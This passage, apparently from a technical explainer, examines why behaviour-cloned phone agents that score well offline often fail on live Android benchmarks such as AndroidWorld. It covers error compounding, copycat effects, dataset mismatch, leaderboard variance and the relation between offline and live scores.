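More data removes the sampling error but not the first term. C is the approximation factor, and for log loss it can grow in proportion to the horizon. So training may pick a model much worse than the best one available, and the gap can widen as tasks get longer.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose that tasks have 20 steps and that training has to choose between two imperfect models:

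| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Perfect on 99% of tasks, hopeless on 1% | Slightly unsure at every step |
| Probability given to the demonstrated action | 1 on the 99%, 0.001 on the rest | 0.95 throughout |
| Average log loss per recording | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Tasks with no mistake | 99% | 36% |

Training selects B, although A would be far more useful, because the log loss penalises A so heavily for the few tasks it gets badly wrong. This problem arises only under misspecification, when the class contains no model that is right everywhere. If it did contain one, that model's loss would be zero and training would select it instead.

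The 36% figure assumes that B picks its actions at random according to its probabilities. An agent that always takes the most probable action would avoid these particular mistakes, so the example exaggerates the danger for such agents. Always taking the most probable action would not help a model when that action is wrong.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, whatever the loss, has an approximation factor C of at least order H in the worst case. The proof's relevance here is limited because it uses models with separate parameters for every step, unlike a language model, and because the best model's distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ᴴ, about one in a million for 20 steps. A method that compares whole trajectories can keep C constant, but it is impractical to compute for large models.

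The severity of the problem depends on how error is measured. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) shows that the approximation factor need not grow with the horizon if distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely tied to the log loss. B is the better model by that measure, but A is better at completing tasks, which is what a phone's owner cares about. Even with a constant factor, the error can grow with the horizon, because the best model's own divergence can add up over the steps.

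### Are small models too small?

Misspecification can amplify a phone agent's errors, but the agent's small size doesn't prove that it is misspecified. That would mean no setting of its weights could reproduce the choices of the person or larger model it imitates from the inputs it receives. Rohatgi and colleagues mention training a weak student on a powerful teacher's output as a case where misspecification may arise. However, operating ordinary apps may not take more than a few billion parameters.

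The offline evidence is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that model size is the main limit on AndroidControl accuracy. UI-TARS-7B-SFT nearly matches its much larger version. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' model was still rising at the largest amount of training data, whereas accuracy should level off when a model reaches the limit of its capacity. This is weak evidence about long tasks, because the recordings are short. The larger UI-TARS model may also share some of the smaller one's limitations.

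Missing information is a more concrete problem than model size. A model that receives only the current screen and a list of past actions can't type in a confirmation code that a person would remember from two screens earlier, however many parameters it has. Low-resolution screenshots cause a similar problem if the demonstrator could read text that the model can't.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mismatch by training robot policies that saw only a short stretch of the past to imitate demonstrators who either relied on memory or used only the current situation. The demonstrator's use of memory had a much stronger effect than accumulating errors on how many actions a robot should carry out before looking again. Giving the policies a longer history removed the benefit of acting without looking. Robots and phones differ in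 many ways, but the study shows why poor imitation on long tasks isn't by itself evidence of accumulating errors.

Copying a larger model has some advantages over copying a person. A larger model can label any number of new screens, including those that follow the student's mistakes, and it may provide a probability for every action. Rohatgi and colleagues use such probabilities to make the log loss more stable, although the dependence on H remains. However, the larger model may base its actions on long reasoning or detailed images that the student doesn't have. The student may then be unable to copy them, for the same reason that it can't copy actions that depend on a person's memory.

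Teachers also make mistakes, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses a simple arithmetic task to study a teacher whose errors spoil every later step. With a 10% corruption rate, the paper's approximation implies that about 26% of 15-step demonstrations contain no errors, compared with only 6% of 31-step ones. Longer demonstrations can therefore be worse training data, even for a student that could represent the teacher perfectly.

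### Learning to repeat the last action

A cloned model can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking very well from the light, so it may never learn to look for pedestrians. When the model itself drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it has no cue to start braking.

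The previous action can play the same role as the light. In the video game Pong, de Haan and colleagues added a symbol to the screen that showed the previous action. The resulting model predicted held-out demonstrations better than a model without the symbol, but it played worse. They also cite earlier experiments on driving in a realistic video game:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
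| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The car had a better offline score but about twice as many collisions when its inputs included its own past path. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

A demonstrator looking for an item in a long list may scroll several times in a row. A model could learn that "scroll" usually follows "scroll", instead of learning to check whether the item has appeared. On a live phone, it might then scroll past the item, reach the bottom and keep scrolling. Each unnecessary scroll enters the history and makes the next one more likely.

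Offline scores can't rule this out. Rawles and colleagues' first agent was more accurate when it saw previous steps, and *HiconAgent* (2025) notes that other studies of supervised fine-tuning also found gains from adding past actions. Some of the gain is surely legitimate, because an agent needs to know what it has already done. But a model that copies the previous action would also score better offline, because that action came from the demonstrator and was nearly always sensible.

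Researchers disagree about the cause. Spencer and colleagues argue that calling it causal confusion is misleading, because the model can observe everything relevant in the usual examples. They say behaviour cloning would learn the right rule with enough varied data and a sufficiently flexible model. On their account, the model relies on the previous action because its data or capacity is limited, and self-induced shift then turns this useful clue into a source of error. This view is more hopeful because it implies that more varied demonstrations could solve the problem.

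A model can also get stuck without copying its last action. Suppose an agent receives the current screen and its last five actions, and always takes the most probable next action. If it has already tapped a button that does nothing five times in a row, and taps it again, its input stays the same. It will then repeat the tap until it runs out of steps.

Other studies attribute repeated actions to too little use of history. *ProBench* (2025) describes agents that repeatedly tap a search box because the screen looks almost the same before and after the box is selected. *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) reports that several models, including one with 3 billion parameters, largely ignored earlier steps when reasoning about the next one. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) attributes many loops to models failing to detect that the screen hasn't changed, or being unable to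 recover. A test could separate these explanations by keeping the screen the same and editing the last action in the history. The model's next action should change to match the edit if it copies its last action, but not if it ignores history.

A model's past errors may make it less accurate later, even when it doesn't repeat them exactly. Sinha and colleagues asked language models to keep a running total, giving them the numbers and telling them which one to add at each turn. They then edited the record of earlier answers to vary the number of mistakes. The more mistakes there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. The task had no screens or apps, so it isolates the effect of errors in the history. A phone agent may have to deal with those errors and an unfamiliar screen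 at once.

### Telling the causes apart

Self-induced shift, dataset mismatch and limited capacity can all make a model with good offline scores fail on a live phone, but each should produce a different pattern of failure.

If self-induced shift is the main cause, the model should do well until its first mistake and much worse afterwards. Returning the phone and the history to the demonstrator's path should restore the model's accuracy. Training examples that start from mistakes should help more than the same number of clean demonstrations, mainly by increasing recoveries rather than preventing first mistakes.

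Dataset mismatch is a difference between the training recordings and the test tasks that exists before the model acts, so it should cause errors from the first step. The model would struggle with an unfamiliar app even if a person had carried out all the earlier steps correctly. Its offline accuracy should be low on new recordings from that app. Training on clean demonstrations of the app should raise that accuracy much more than training on examples of recovery in other apps.

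If errors come from the model's limited capacity, they should persist on familiar apps and even on the training recordings, however many demonstrations there are. A larger model with the same data and inputs should do better. If a larger model does no better but a longer history or a sharper screenshot helps, the problem is missing information.

These causes can also add to one another. An unfamiliar app makes a first mistake more likely, and the model then has to recover in an app it doesn't know. If a new agent is larger, has seen more apps and receives a longer history, its higher success rate alone wouldn't show which of these changes helped.

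## What happens when the same models act on a live phone

AppVLM, a 3-billion-parameter agent that Papoudakis and colleagues fine-tuned on AndroidControl, provides the clearest evidence of how a model trained by imitation performs when it moves from recorded demonstrations to a live phone. Given only the goal, it matched 73.9% of the demonstrators' steps on familiar material and about 65% on unfamiliar tasks and apps. On an emulated phone, the same model completed 11.4% of 82 AndroidWorld tasks.

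### AppVLM with cloning alone

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, but Papoudakis and colleagues left out those that require the agent to answer a question, draw, or only confirm that something is already true. The remaining 82 are slightly harder on average. Each agent attempted every task three times, with new names, numbers and other details each time, for 246 attempts per agent.

A program checked the phone after every action and counted the task as complete as soon as the phone was in the right state. This made the test easier than usual, because the agent never had to output "finish", the action that Li and colleagues' model got right least often.

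All scores in the table are percentages. T3A, which prompts GPT-4o with a text description of the screen, was the best of the three GPT-4o agents compared.

| Agent | Step accuracy, familiar | Step accuracy, new apps | Live: easy | Live: medium | Live: hard | Live: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppVLM, cloning only | 73.9 | 65.4 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3 8B, cloning only | 65.5 | 57.1 | 31.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 17.5 |
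| GPT-4o with T3A | 56.1 | 54.2 | 64.9 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 41.9 |
| AppVLM, after live practice | 69.0 | 62.2 | 57.9 | 27.4 | 8.3 | 37.8 |

The cloned AppVLM succeeded in 28 attempts, 25 of them on easy tasks. It completed only three of its 132 attempts at medium and hard tasks. Llama-3, which read the accessibility tree instead of a screenshot, succeeded 43 times. Its lead of 15 successes is fairly weak evidence that it was better, because three attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

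The 73.9% and 11.4% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is per step and the second is per task. If steps were independent, a model with 65.4% accuracy per step would complete 12% of five-step tasks and 1.4% of ten-step tasks. AndroidWorld's shortest step limit is 10. If the limits are generally about twice what a person needs, as in the contact task, even the shortest tasks take around five steps. The live score of 11.4% is therefore no worse than we would expect if steps were independent, and it doesn't show on its own that the model became less accurate after its mistakes.

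Papoudakis and colleagues illustrate a common failure with a task to record audio and save it under a given name. The agent made the recording and reached the file name box, which already contained text. It typed the new name without deleting the old text, so it failed a task it had otherwise done correctly.

They attribute this partly to AndroidControl, which has no tasks where the demonstrator must clear a field first, and partly to the small model's limited reasoning. Every earlier action was right, so self-induced shift didn't cause the error. The model also couldn't use the phone's clipboard, another operation absent from its training data.

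### Practice on the test tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues then trained AppVLM on its own successful attempts at AndroidWorld tasks. Each round worked like this:

1. Run the model several times on every task, choosing actions with extra randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. Run it again on the tasks that it has solved fewer than ten times.
3. Throw away all failed attempts. In the successful ones, delete any step that left the screen unchanged.
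4. Duplicate the rarer successes so that easy tasks don't dominate.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result, using the same loss as in behaviour cloning.

| Stage | Step accuracy on AndroidControl | Success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 73.9% | 11.4% |
| Round 1 | 72.5% | 17.9% |
| Round 2 | 71.0% | 23.2% |
| Round 3 | 66.0% | 30.5% |
| Round 4 | 64.3% | 35.0% |
| Final model | 69.0% | 37.8% |

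The researchers went back to the version trained only on AndroidControl and fine-tuned it once on all the data collected in the rounds. This final model came within about four points of the best GPT-4o agent.

From the first round to the fourth, live success nearly doubled while offline accuracy fell by eight points. Part of the fall comes from the "wait" action. AndroidControl's demonstrators usually waited after opening an app, so a model has to output "wait" there to match them. AndroidWorld already pauses for two seconds after every action, and waiting rarely changes the screen, so step 3 deleted most of the waits from the new training data. The retrained model then skipped them, which did not hurt its live success but counted as an error offline.

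Papoudakis and colleagues don't say how many of the eight points this explains, but scoring the models again without the "wait" steps would show it. Some real forgetting is also likely, since the rounds used no AndroidControl data.

The retrained model learned to clear the text field by long-pressing the old file name and deleting it before typing the new one, although long presses make up less than 1% of the actions in AndroidControl. Random variation in step 1 must have produced this sequence at least once, and training then made it more likely. The method can't help with a task the model never solves, because such a task adds nothing to the training data.

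An important limitation of the live gains is that the training attempts and the test use the same task templates. A test task might have a new file name or phone number, but the model has practised the same job in the same app. The 37.8% therefore measures performance on practised tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues didn't hold back any AndroidWorld templates to test whether the skills carried over to new ones.

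The human recordings in AndroidControl were still useful as preparation for live practice. Training on them alone produced an agent that scored 11.4% live. When Papoudakis and colleagues trained a model on the collected AndroidWorld attempts without first training it on AndroidControl, it reached only 22.4%, about 15 points lower than with both.

### Dataset mismatch or self-induced shift?

Some of AppVLM's trouble before live practice clearly came from dataset mismatch. Its offline accuracy was already eight or nine points lower on unfamiliar AndroidControl material, and shift caused by the model's own actions can't explain that drop because it doesn't affect offline scores. AndroidWorld could be even more unfamiliar.

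Finding out would require demonstrating the 82 AndroidWorld tasks by hand and measuring AppVLM's step accuracy on those recordings. An accuracy far below 65% would suggest that mismatch is the main problem. If accuracy were close to 74% but live success were still much lower than the recordings implied, the model's own mistakes would be the more likely cause. Papoudakis and colleagues report no such measurement.

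The practice rounds don't settle the matter either, because they gave the model experience of the apps and tasks as well as screens that its own actions had produced. Familiarity with the apps and tasks probably produced most of the improvement. The training data left out every failed attempt and every tap that had no visible effect, so it contained few examples of recovery. If the model opened the wrong page, went back and then succeeded, that attempt would stay in the data, but training on it would also teach the model to make the wrong tap. A useful control would be a second copy of the model trained on human demonstrations of the same tasks.

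### Changing the device instead of the task

Lee, Min and colleagues (2024), in *B-MoCA*, varied the phone while keeping the tasks the same. They created 45 emulated devices that differed in icon position and size, wallpaper, language and device model, and set aside ten for testing. On each of the other 35, people demonstrated the same six tasks, such as setting an alarm for every weekday or dialling a number. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the resulting 210 demonstrations.

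The fine-tuned model predicted the actions in its training data accurately but had limited success live, even on the 35 training devices. Lee and colleagues observed that it failed to recover from its errors. Neither new tasks nor new device settings can explain the failures on those 35 devices, so they are better evidence than anything in the AppVLM results that a model's own mistakes cause it trouble.

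The evidence is still incomplete because Lee and colleagues don't count the errors the model made or corrected, and small errors add up even without any shift.

On the ten test devices, the model could set alarms when the settings were similar to those in training. It failed on devices set to Korean and on a tablet, and it failed the language-settings and Wikipedia tasks on most test devices. Both causes may have contributed to these failures.

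For a second agent in the same study, the main problem was instead the mismatch between its training and test devices. This agent was a much smaller network that chose from 385 possible actions based on the screenshot, most of them taps on a fixed grid. After behaviour cloning on demonstrations of the same tasks and devices, it completed the language-settings task more than 90% of the time on the training devices but less than 60% of the time on the test devices. Training on more devices helped. Its success rate on the test devices was 23% with demonstrations from 7 devices and 53% with demonstrations from 35. The results on the training devices show that behaviour cloning can produce an agent that works well live, at least on a task and devices it has seen.

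### Demonstrations from the test apps

In *AndroidLab*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the mismatch between training and test apps by fine-tuning six open models on 726 demonstrations from the same nine apps as their live benchmark of 138 tasks. Three of the models have more than 8 billion parameters. The text models received a compressed accessibility tree, and the multimodal models received a screenshot with numbered elements.

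| Model | Parameters | Success before | Success after | Actions that changed the screen, before | Actions that changed the screen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (text) | 8 billion | 2.2% | 23.9% | 52.8% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2 (text) | 7 billion | 4.4% | 19.6% | 67.3% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 (text) | 9 billion | 7.3% | 21.0% | 58.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-VL (multimodal) | 7 billion | 3.6% | 18.1% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
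| Llama-3.2-Vision (multimodal) | 11 billion | 1.5% | 10.1% | 50.8% | 87.9% |
| CogVLM2 (multimodal) | 19 billion | 0.7% | 11.6% | 18.0% | 85.6% |

Fine-tuning on a small dataset raised the average success rate from 4.59% to 21.50% for the text models and from 1.93% to 13.28% for the multimodal ones. The best fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1, did nearly as well as GPT-4o, which scored 25.4% when given the same kind of text.

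The last two columns show that much of the improvement was in basic operation. Before fine-tuning, about half of Llama-3.1's actions had no effect on the screen. Afterwards, more than nine in ten changed it, but the model still failed three-quarters of the tasks, since an action can change the screen and still be wrong.

AndroidLab also started each task inside the right app, because agents in early trials had failed when they couldn't launch it. Opening an app was the action that Li and colleagues' model recognised best in AndroidControl, so a step that stops one agent at the start may be easy for another trained on a particular set of recordings.

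Training on the apps used in the test wasn't enough to make the models reliable, but AndroidLab can't show why. The models might have needed more than 726 demonstrations, struggled with new tasks in familiar apps, or failed to recover from errors. Xu and colleagues don't report step accuracy on held-out recordings, so the live results can't be compared with an offline score.

### Small agents in late 2026

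GUI-Owl-1.5-2B, a current 2-billion-parameter model specialised for operating screens, solves about 67% of the full set of 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The larger AppVLM completed 11.4% of its 82 tasks after cloning and 37.8% after practising them. A model this small can therefore do much more than AppVLM did, though GUI-Owl had a newer starting model and different training data.

*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GUI-Owl models were trained with reinforcement learning on screen tasks, so GUI-Owl's score isn't a result for behaviour cloning alone. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, the supervised fine-tuned model with the best offline scores among the small models that Qu and colleagues compared, solves only about a quarter of AndroidWorld tasks.

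Lim and colleagues needed baseline scores for their study of error recovery, so they reran many published agents both on an ordinary Android emulator and in a container. The container is a packaged copy of the emulator and its software that should behave the same on any server.

| Model | Published score | Emulator | Container |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
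| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 71.6% | 72.4% | 54.3% |
| MAI-UI-2B | 49.1% | 44.0% | 37.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 61.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 33.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

GUI-Owl-1.5-2B scores nearly the same in the container as in its published result, which makes its score one of the more trustworthy in the field. MAI-UI-8B scores 19 points lower in the container, and the 8-billion-parameter GUI-Owl that reasons before acting scores 18 points lower. Qwen3-VL-8B scores six points higher. The container is therefore not harder for every model, and which of two models scores higher can depend on the setup.

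In a third measurement of GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) recorded 43.1% on the standard tasks in *AndroidReality*, at least 20 points below both of Lim and colleagues' results.

Chance accounts for some of the variation. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B solved 78 of 116 tasks (67%) in the container. If the tasks were independent samples of what people ask phones to do, the 95% confidence interval would run from 58% to 75%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks in the same app share menus and routes, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together. Intervals that ignore this are too narrow. A lead of three or four points in a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

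### What a score of 100% means

On 9 November 2026, the public AndroidWorld leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, each from a single run. These systems combine a model with several other components. The best result for a model working by itself was 80.2%, from a 9-billion-parameter model. The benchmark's human score is 80%.

Minitap also scored 100%. It divides the work among five language-model agents that plan, track progress, read the screen, decide and act. The 100% is a pass@3 score, meaning that the system solved every task in at least one of three runs (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*). Its average success rate was 98.0%, and it solved 94.0% of the tasks in all three runs.

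The average is more useful to a phone owner. D'Oro and colleagues explain that pass@k, the general form of this score, comes from code generation, where a program that fails its tests can be thrown away. But a phone agent's failed attempt may already have deleted a file or sent a message.

Minitap's result is little evidence about small models, because a large model makes the system's decisions. Favreau and colleagues tested an earlier version on 90 tasks, with a large model making the main decisions and a mix of cheaper models in the other roles, and it scored 79.4%. The score stayed the same when Qwen3-VL-8B took over all the other roles, but fell to 10.0% when they kept the original mix and gave Qwen3-VL-8B only the main decisions. Qwen3-VL-8B solves about half of AndroidWorld when it works alone, so the system's prompts and division of labour probably suit it badly.

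Minitap has a time limit instead of AndroidWorld's limit on the number of actions. The earlier version exceeded AndroidWorld's limit in 18% of its successful runs. A slow agent that eventually corrects its mistakes can therefore pass under Minitap's rules when it would fail under the usual ones.

Some tasks also have faulty checks. In one, the agent has to find the first calendar event after 3 pm, but the answer marked correct is an event that starts at exactly 3 pm. In another, the agent has to copy expenses from a file where some notes end in "Reimbursable", and the checker rejects any note copied with that word. Favreau and colleagues' earlier version never solved the second task. Their final version has a rule that covers it, which they developed while working on the same task templates.

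AndroidWorld's changing names and numbers make it harder to memorise than a benchmark that starts every task from an identical state, though D'Oro and colleagues rate its variety as partial. To show that a fixed start can mislead, they saved a leading model's successful attempts on MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, and replayed the taps without looking at the screen. The replay solved 41.5% of tasks, more than the model's own 32.7%, because it kept any success from several tries. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, where the data, colours and starting screens vary, the replay solved 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

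### Pop-ups, larger text and dropped taps

Liu and colleagues made AndroidWorld behave more like a phone in daily use by adding 24 kinds of disturbance, such as larger text, a rotated screen, advertisements, permission requests and taps that don't register. They kept the tasks and the checks on the final state the same. All eight open agents they tested, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, lost between 13 and 36 points.

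Changes to the screen's appearance harmed performance most consistently. When the text size or orientation changed, agents often tapped where a button would normally have been, missed, and tapped the same place again. Dropped and delayed taps did the least harm, because the same habit of repeating an action is the right response to them.

Interruptions hurt some agents much more than others. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B lost 29.5 points when pop-ups and other unexpected screens appeared, while the 4-billion-parameter version lost 2.3, partly because its score without interruptions was already low. Some agents closed a pop-up and carried on, while others worked through the advertisement or form as if it were part of the task and used up most of their steps. Even after closing a pop-up, agents sometimes failed a task that they had completed without the interruption, because they resumed at the wrong point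 or stopped too early.

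## How well offline scores predict live success

The first check of offline scores against human judgement was encouraging. Rawles and colleagues had a person assess attempts by the version of their behaviour-cloned agent that sees previous steps. An attempt passed only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. They compared the pass rate with two offline scores, step accuracy and the share of recordings in which the agent matched every step.

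Across four test sets, step accuracy tended to be higher where human judges' pass rate was higher. Rawles and colleagues concluded that action matching is a reasonable approximation of true success, especially for short tasks. The share of recordings in which every action matched was lower than the pass rate, because the judges accepted some actions that the matching program rejected, such as using the phone's back button instead of the app's own.

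The check was small, covering one agent and only Google's apps. Test sets averaged 86.5 episodes, so a 50% pass rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A correlation across four test sets shows only that the agent did worse on the harder sets both offline and live. It doesn't show that offline scores can be used to predict which of two agents will do better live.

The pass rule is a bigger limitation because a single wrong action failed the attempt, even if the agent could have corrected it. The check therefore tested how well the program recognises correct actions, but not recovery, which AndroidWorld rewards.

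### Valid actions that earn no credit

Suppose the task is to turn on the dark theme. The demonstrator opens Settings, taps Display, taps the dark theme switch and finishes. A model opens Settings and taps the search bar instead, which would also work. The offline test marks this tap wrong and then shows the Display page, where the model taps the switch and finishes. The model gets three of the four steps right, but the task counts as a failure.

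The tap on the search bar is valid but gets no credit. Simply accepting the tap wouldn't be enough to fix the scoring, because the test doesn't show whether the model would then have typed a sensible search and chosen the right result.

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example in which the model with the higher offline score does worse in live use. The table applies those numbers to the Settings page, on the assumption that this one choice decides whether the task succeeds.

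| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Taps Display, like the demonstrator | 20% | 40% |
| Taps the search bar | 70% | 10% |
| Taps something useless | 10% | 50% |
| Offline score | 20% | 40% |
| Live success | 90% | 50% |

Model B has twice the offline score but fails five times as often. Training can also raise a model's offline score without making it better at the task, for example by teaching it to prefer the menu over the search bar. Yang and colleagues warn that such a model may even get worse, because it has fewer alternatives to fall back on when something goes wrong.

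Errors in the recordings can also make a correct action look wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have the wrong action type or location. They used a 32-billion-parameter model to check recorded actions against the step instructions, and kept 398 of 500 sampled steps. But UI-TARS-7B-SFT matches 94.8% of AndroidControl's recorded actions when given those instructions, which is surprising if a fifth of the actions are wrong. Either the checking model rejected some correct actions or UI-TARS learned to reproduce the errors.

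### A lower bound on live success

Yang and colleagues derive a formula that connects the two scores:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − v)

- J is the live success rate.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is offline matching, the average probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's action in recorded situations.
- v is the average probability that it gives to other valid actions in those situations.
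- C is the state mismatch between live use and the recordings.

C is the largest of a set of ratios, one for each situation the model could be in at each step. Each ratio is the probability that the model is in that situation at that step, divided by the situation's share of the recordings.

The proof is short:

1. Assume that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action.
2. The chance of failure is then at most the sum of the chances of an invalid action at each step.
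3. In recorded situations, the average chance of an invalid action is 1 − M − v. No situation is more than C times as common live, so the chance at each live step is at most C × (1 − M − v).
4. Adding up H steps gives the largest possible failure rate, and subtracting it from 1 gives the bound.

Take a ten-step task and an offline score of 0.74, about the same as AppVLM's on familiar material:

| Uncredited valid probability, v | State mismatch, C | Lower bound on live success |
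|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None (−1.6) |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 2 | None (−0.2) |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.80 |

A negative number means that the formula guarantees nothing, though the model may still succeed. The same offline score can give a guarantee of 80% or none at all, depending on v and C, which an ordinary offline test doesn't measure. Researchers could estimate v by having people judge a sample of the actions that didn't match, but they would have to run the model live to estimate C.

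When v = 0 and C = 1, the formula reduces to the linear bound from the theory of first mistakes. That bound doesn't need C, because a model that has matched every action so far is still on the demonstrator's path. But a model can also leave that path without making a mistake, by taking a different valid route. If every demonstrator used the menu, for example, their recordings can't show how well the model does on the search page. The bound therefore depends more on recordings of other routes when the model deserves more credit for taking them.

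The most demanding assumption is that the recordings cover every situation the model can reach. If a mistake leads to a situation that no recording contains, C is undefined and the bound doesn't apply, so the bound is least useful for the mistakes that a model most needs to recover from. A situation includes the history as well as the current screen, so even a familiar screen can fall outside the recordings if the history contains a wrong tap that no demonstrator made.

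No model reaches C = 1 under Yang and colleagues' definition, which also makes it an ideal. In a collection of ten-step tasks, first steps make up a tenth of the recordings, but every live run begins with one. At least one starting situation is therefore at least ten times as common at step 1 as in the recordings, so C is at least 10 even for a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Averaging the model's visits over the whole task before comparing them with the recordings would fix this without breaking the proof. The values of 1 and 2 in the table make most sense with that change.

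The assumption in step 1 can also fail if a model takes only valid actions but chooses such a long route that it runs out of steps.

### Offline and live scores during training

Yang and colleagues use the bound to argue that a model should stay close to its starting point during reinforcement learning. Both stages of their method use recordings instead of a live phone.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 81,000 recorded steps, mostly from phones, with reasoning written by GPT-4.1. Training on long reasoning made the models less accurate at locating what to tap. To counter this, Yang and colleagues added copies of the examples without the reasoning. They also usually weighted action tokens twice as heavily as reasoning tokens, and screen-coordinate tokens four times as heavily.

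In the second stage, the model generates eight actions for each of 40,000 recorded steps, and training rewards the ones that match the demonstrator's. Training also penalizes changes in the model's probabilities from those of the first-stage version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Yang and colleagues prove that a small divergence limits both C and v. The limit on C is too loose to give a useful number, because it depends on how rare the rarest recorded situation is. With 81,000 distinct situations, ten steps and a divergence of 0.01, it would still allow C to grow by more than 100,000. The proof supports the general idea that a model that changes less will meet fewer new situations.

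To test the idea, Yang and colleagues saved versions of their 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models during reinforcement learning and scored them offline on AndroidControl and live on AndroidWorld. With the penalty, the correlation between offline and live scores was 0.89, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.83. Without it, these correlations were 0.63 and 0.53, and the training reward kept rising while performance on both tests got worse.

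A correlation of 0.89 suggests that offline scores can help a developer choose between versions of the same model. The evidence that the penalty affects the correlation is weaker. The reported significance levels imply only about 14 saved versions in each group, and with groups that small, a difference between 0.89 and 0.63 could easily arise by chance. The versions also come from the same few training runs, so they provide less evidence than 14 separately trained models would.

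The full method raised the live success rates of all four models on 115 AndroidWorld tasks, with a limit of 20 steps. Success rose from 3.5% to 25.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 7.8% to 29.6% for the 7-billion one. For the two models that started from the newer Qwen3-VL, it rose from 27.0% to 42.6% with 4 billion parameters and from 30.4% to 42.6% with 8 billion. Offline accuracy also rose for all four models.

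The stages of training for the 3-billion-parameter model show a less consistent relationship. Offline accuracy here is for AndroidControl with the goal alone.

| Training | Offline accuracy | Live success |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Adding examples without reasoning | 45.5% | 11.3% |
| Adding extra weight on actions | 44.5% | 13.0% |
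| Adding reinforcement learning, no penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Adding reinforcement learning, with penalty | 55.8% | 25.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning (behaviour cloning with added reasoning) raised offline accuracy by nine points but the number of live tasks solved by only two. The next two changes raised the number of solved tasks from 6 to 15, while offline accuracy fell by one point. That drop is well within the noise for a test of 398 steps, but the offline score did not reflect the live improvement. AppVLM's practice rounds are a stronger example of the same problem, because its live success rose as its offline accuracy fell.

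Yang and colleagues also tried to avoid penalizing valid actions that differed from the demonstrator's. When few of the eight proposed actions matched the demonstrator's, they reduced the penalty for the others, on the assumption that some may be valid alternatives. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty was 69% of normal with one match, 88% with two and 100% with three or more.

This raised the model's offline accuracy from 59.8% to 62.3% and its live success from 39.1% to 42.6%, but the live gain is only four tasks, which is weak evidence. A low number of matches may also mean that the model is simply wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues chose settings that work in the opposite direction, reducing the penalty only when nearly all the actions match.

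### Comparing different models

Choosing between unrelated models is harder than choosing between versions of one model. Qu and colleagues compared the offline scores of six models with their success rates on AndroidWorld. They also tested a "semi-online" score, which uses the same recorded screens but changes the history:

1. Show the model a recorded screen and compare its action with the demonstrator's.
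2. If the two match, add the model's own action and reasoning to the history for later steps.
3. If they don't match, add the demonstrator's action instead.
4. Move on to the next recorded screen in either case.

In the dark theme example, a model that correctly opens Settings would get its own note about that step as input for the next step. If it then taps the search bar, the test replaces that tap with the demonstrator's tap on Display.

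| Model | Offline accuracy | Semi-online accuracy | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

A straight-line relationship with ordinary offline accuracy accounts for 48% of the variation in live success (R-squared = 0.48), compared with 62% for semi-online accuracy (R-squared = 0.62). Qu and colleagues take this as support for the semi-online test, but not as a reason to replace live testing.

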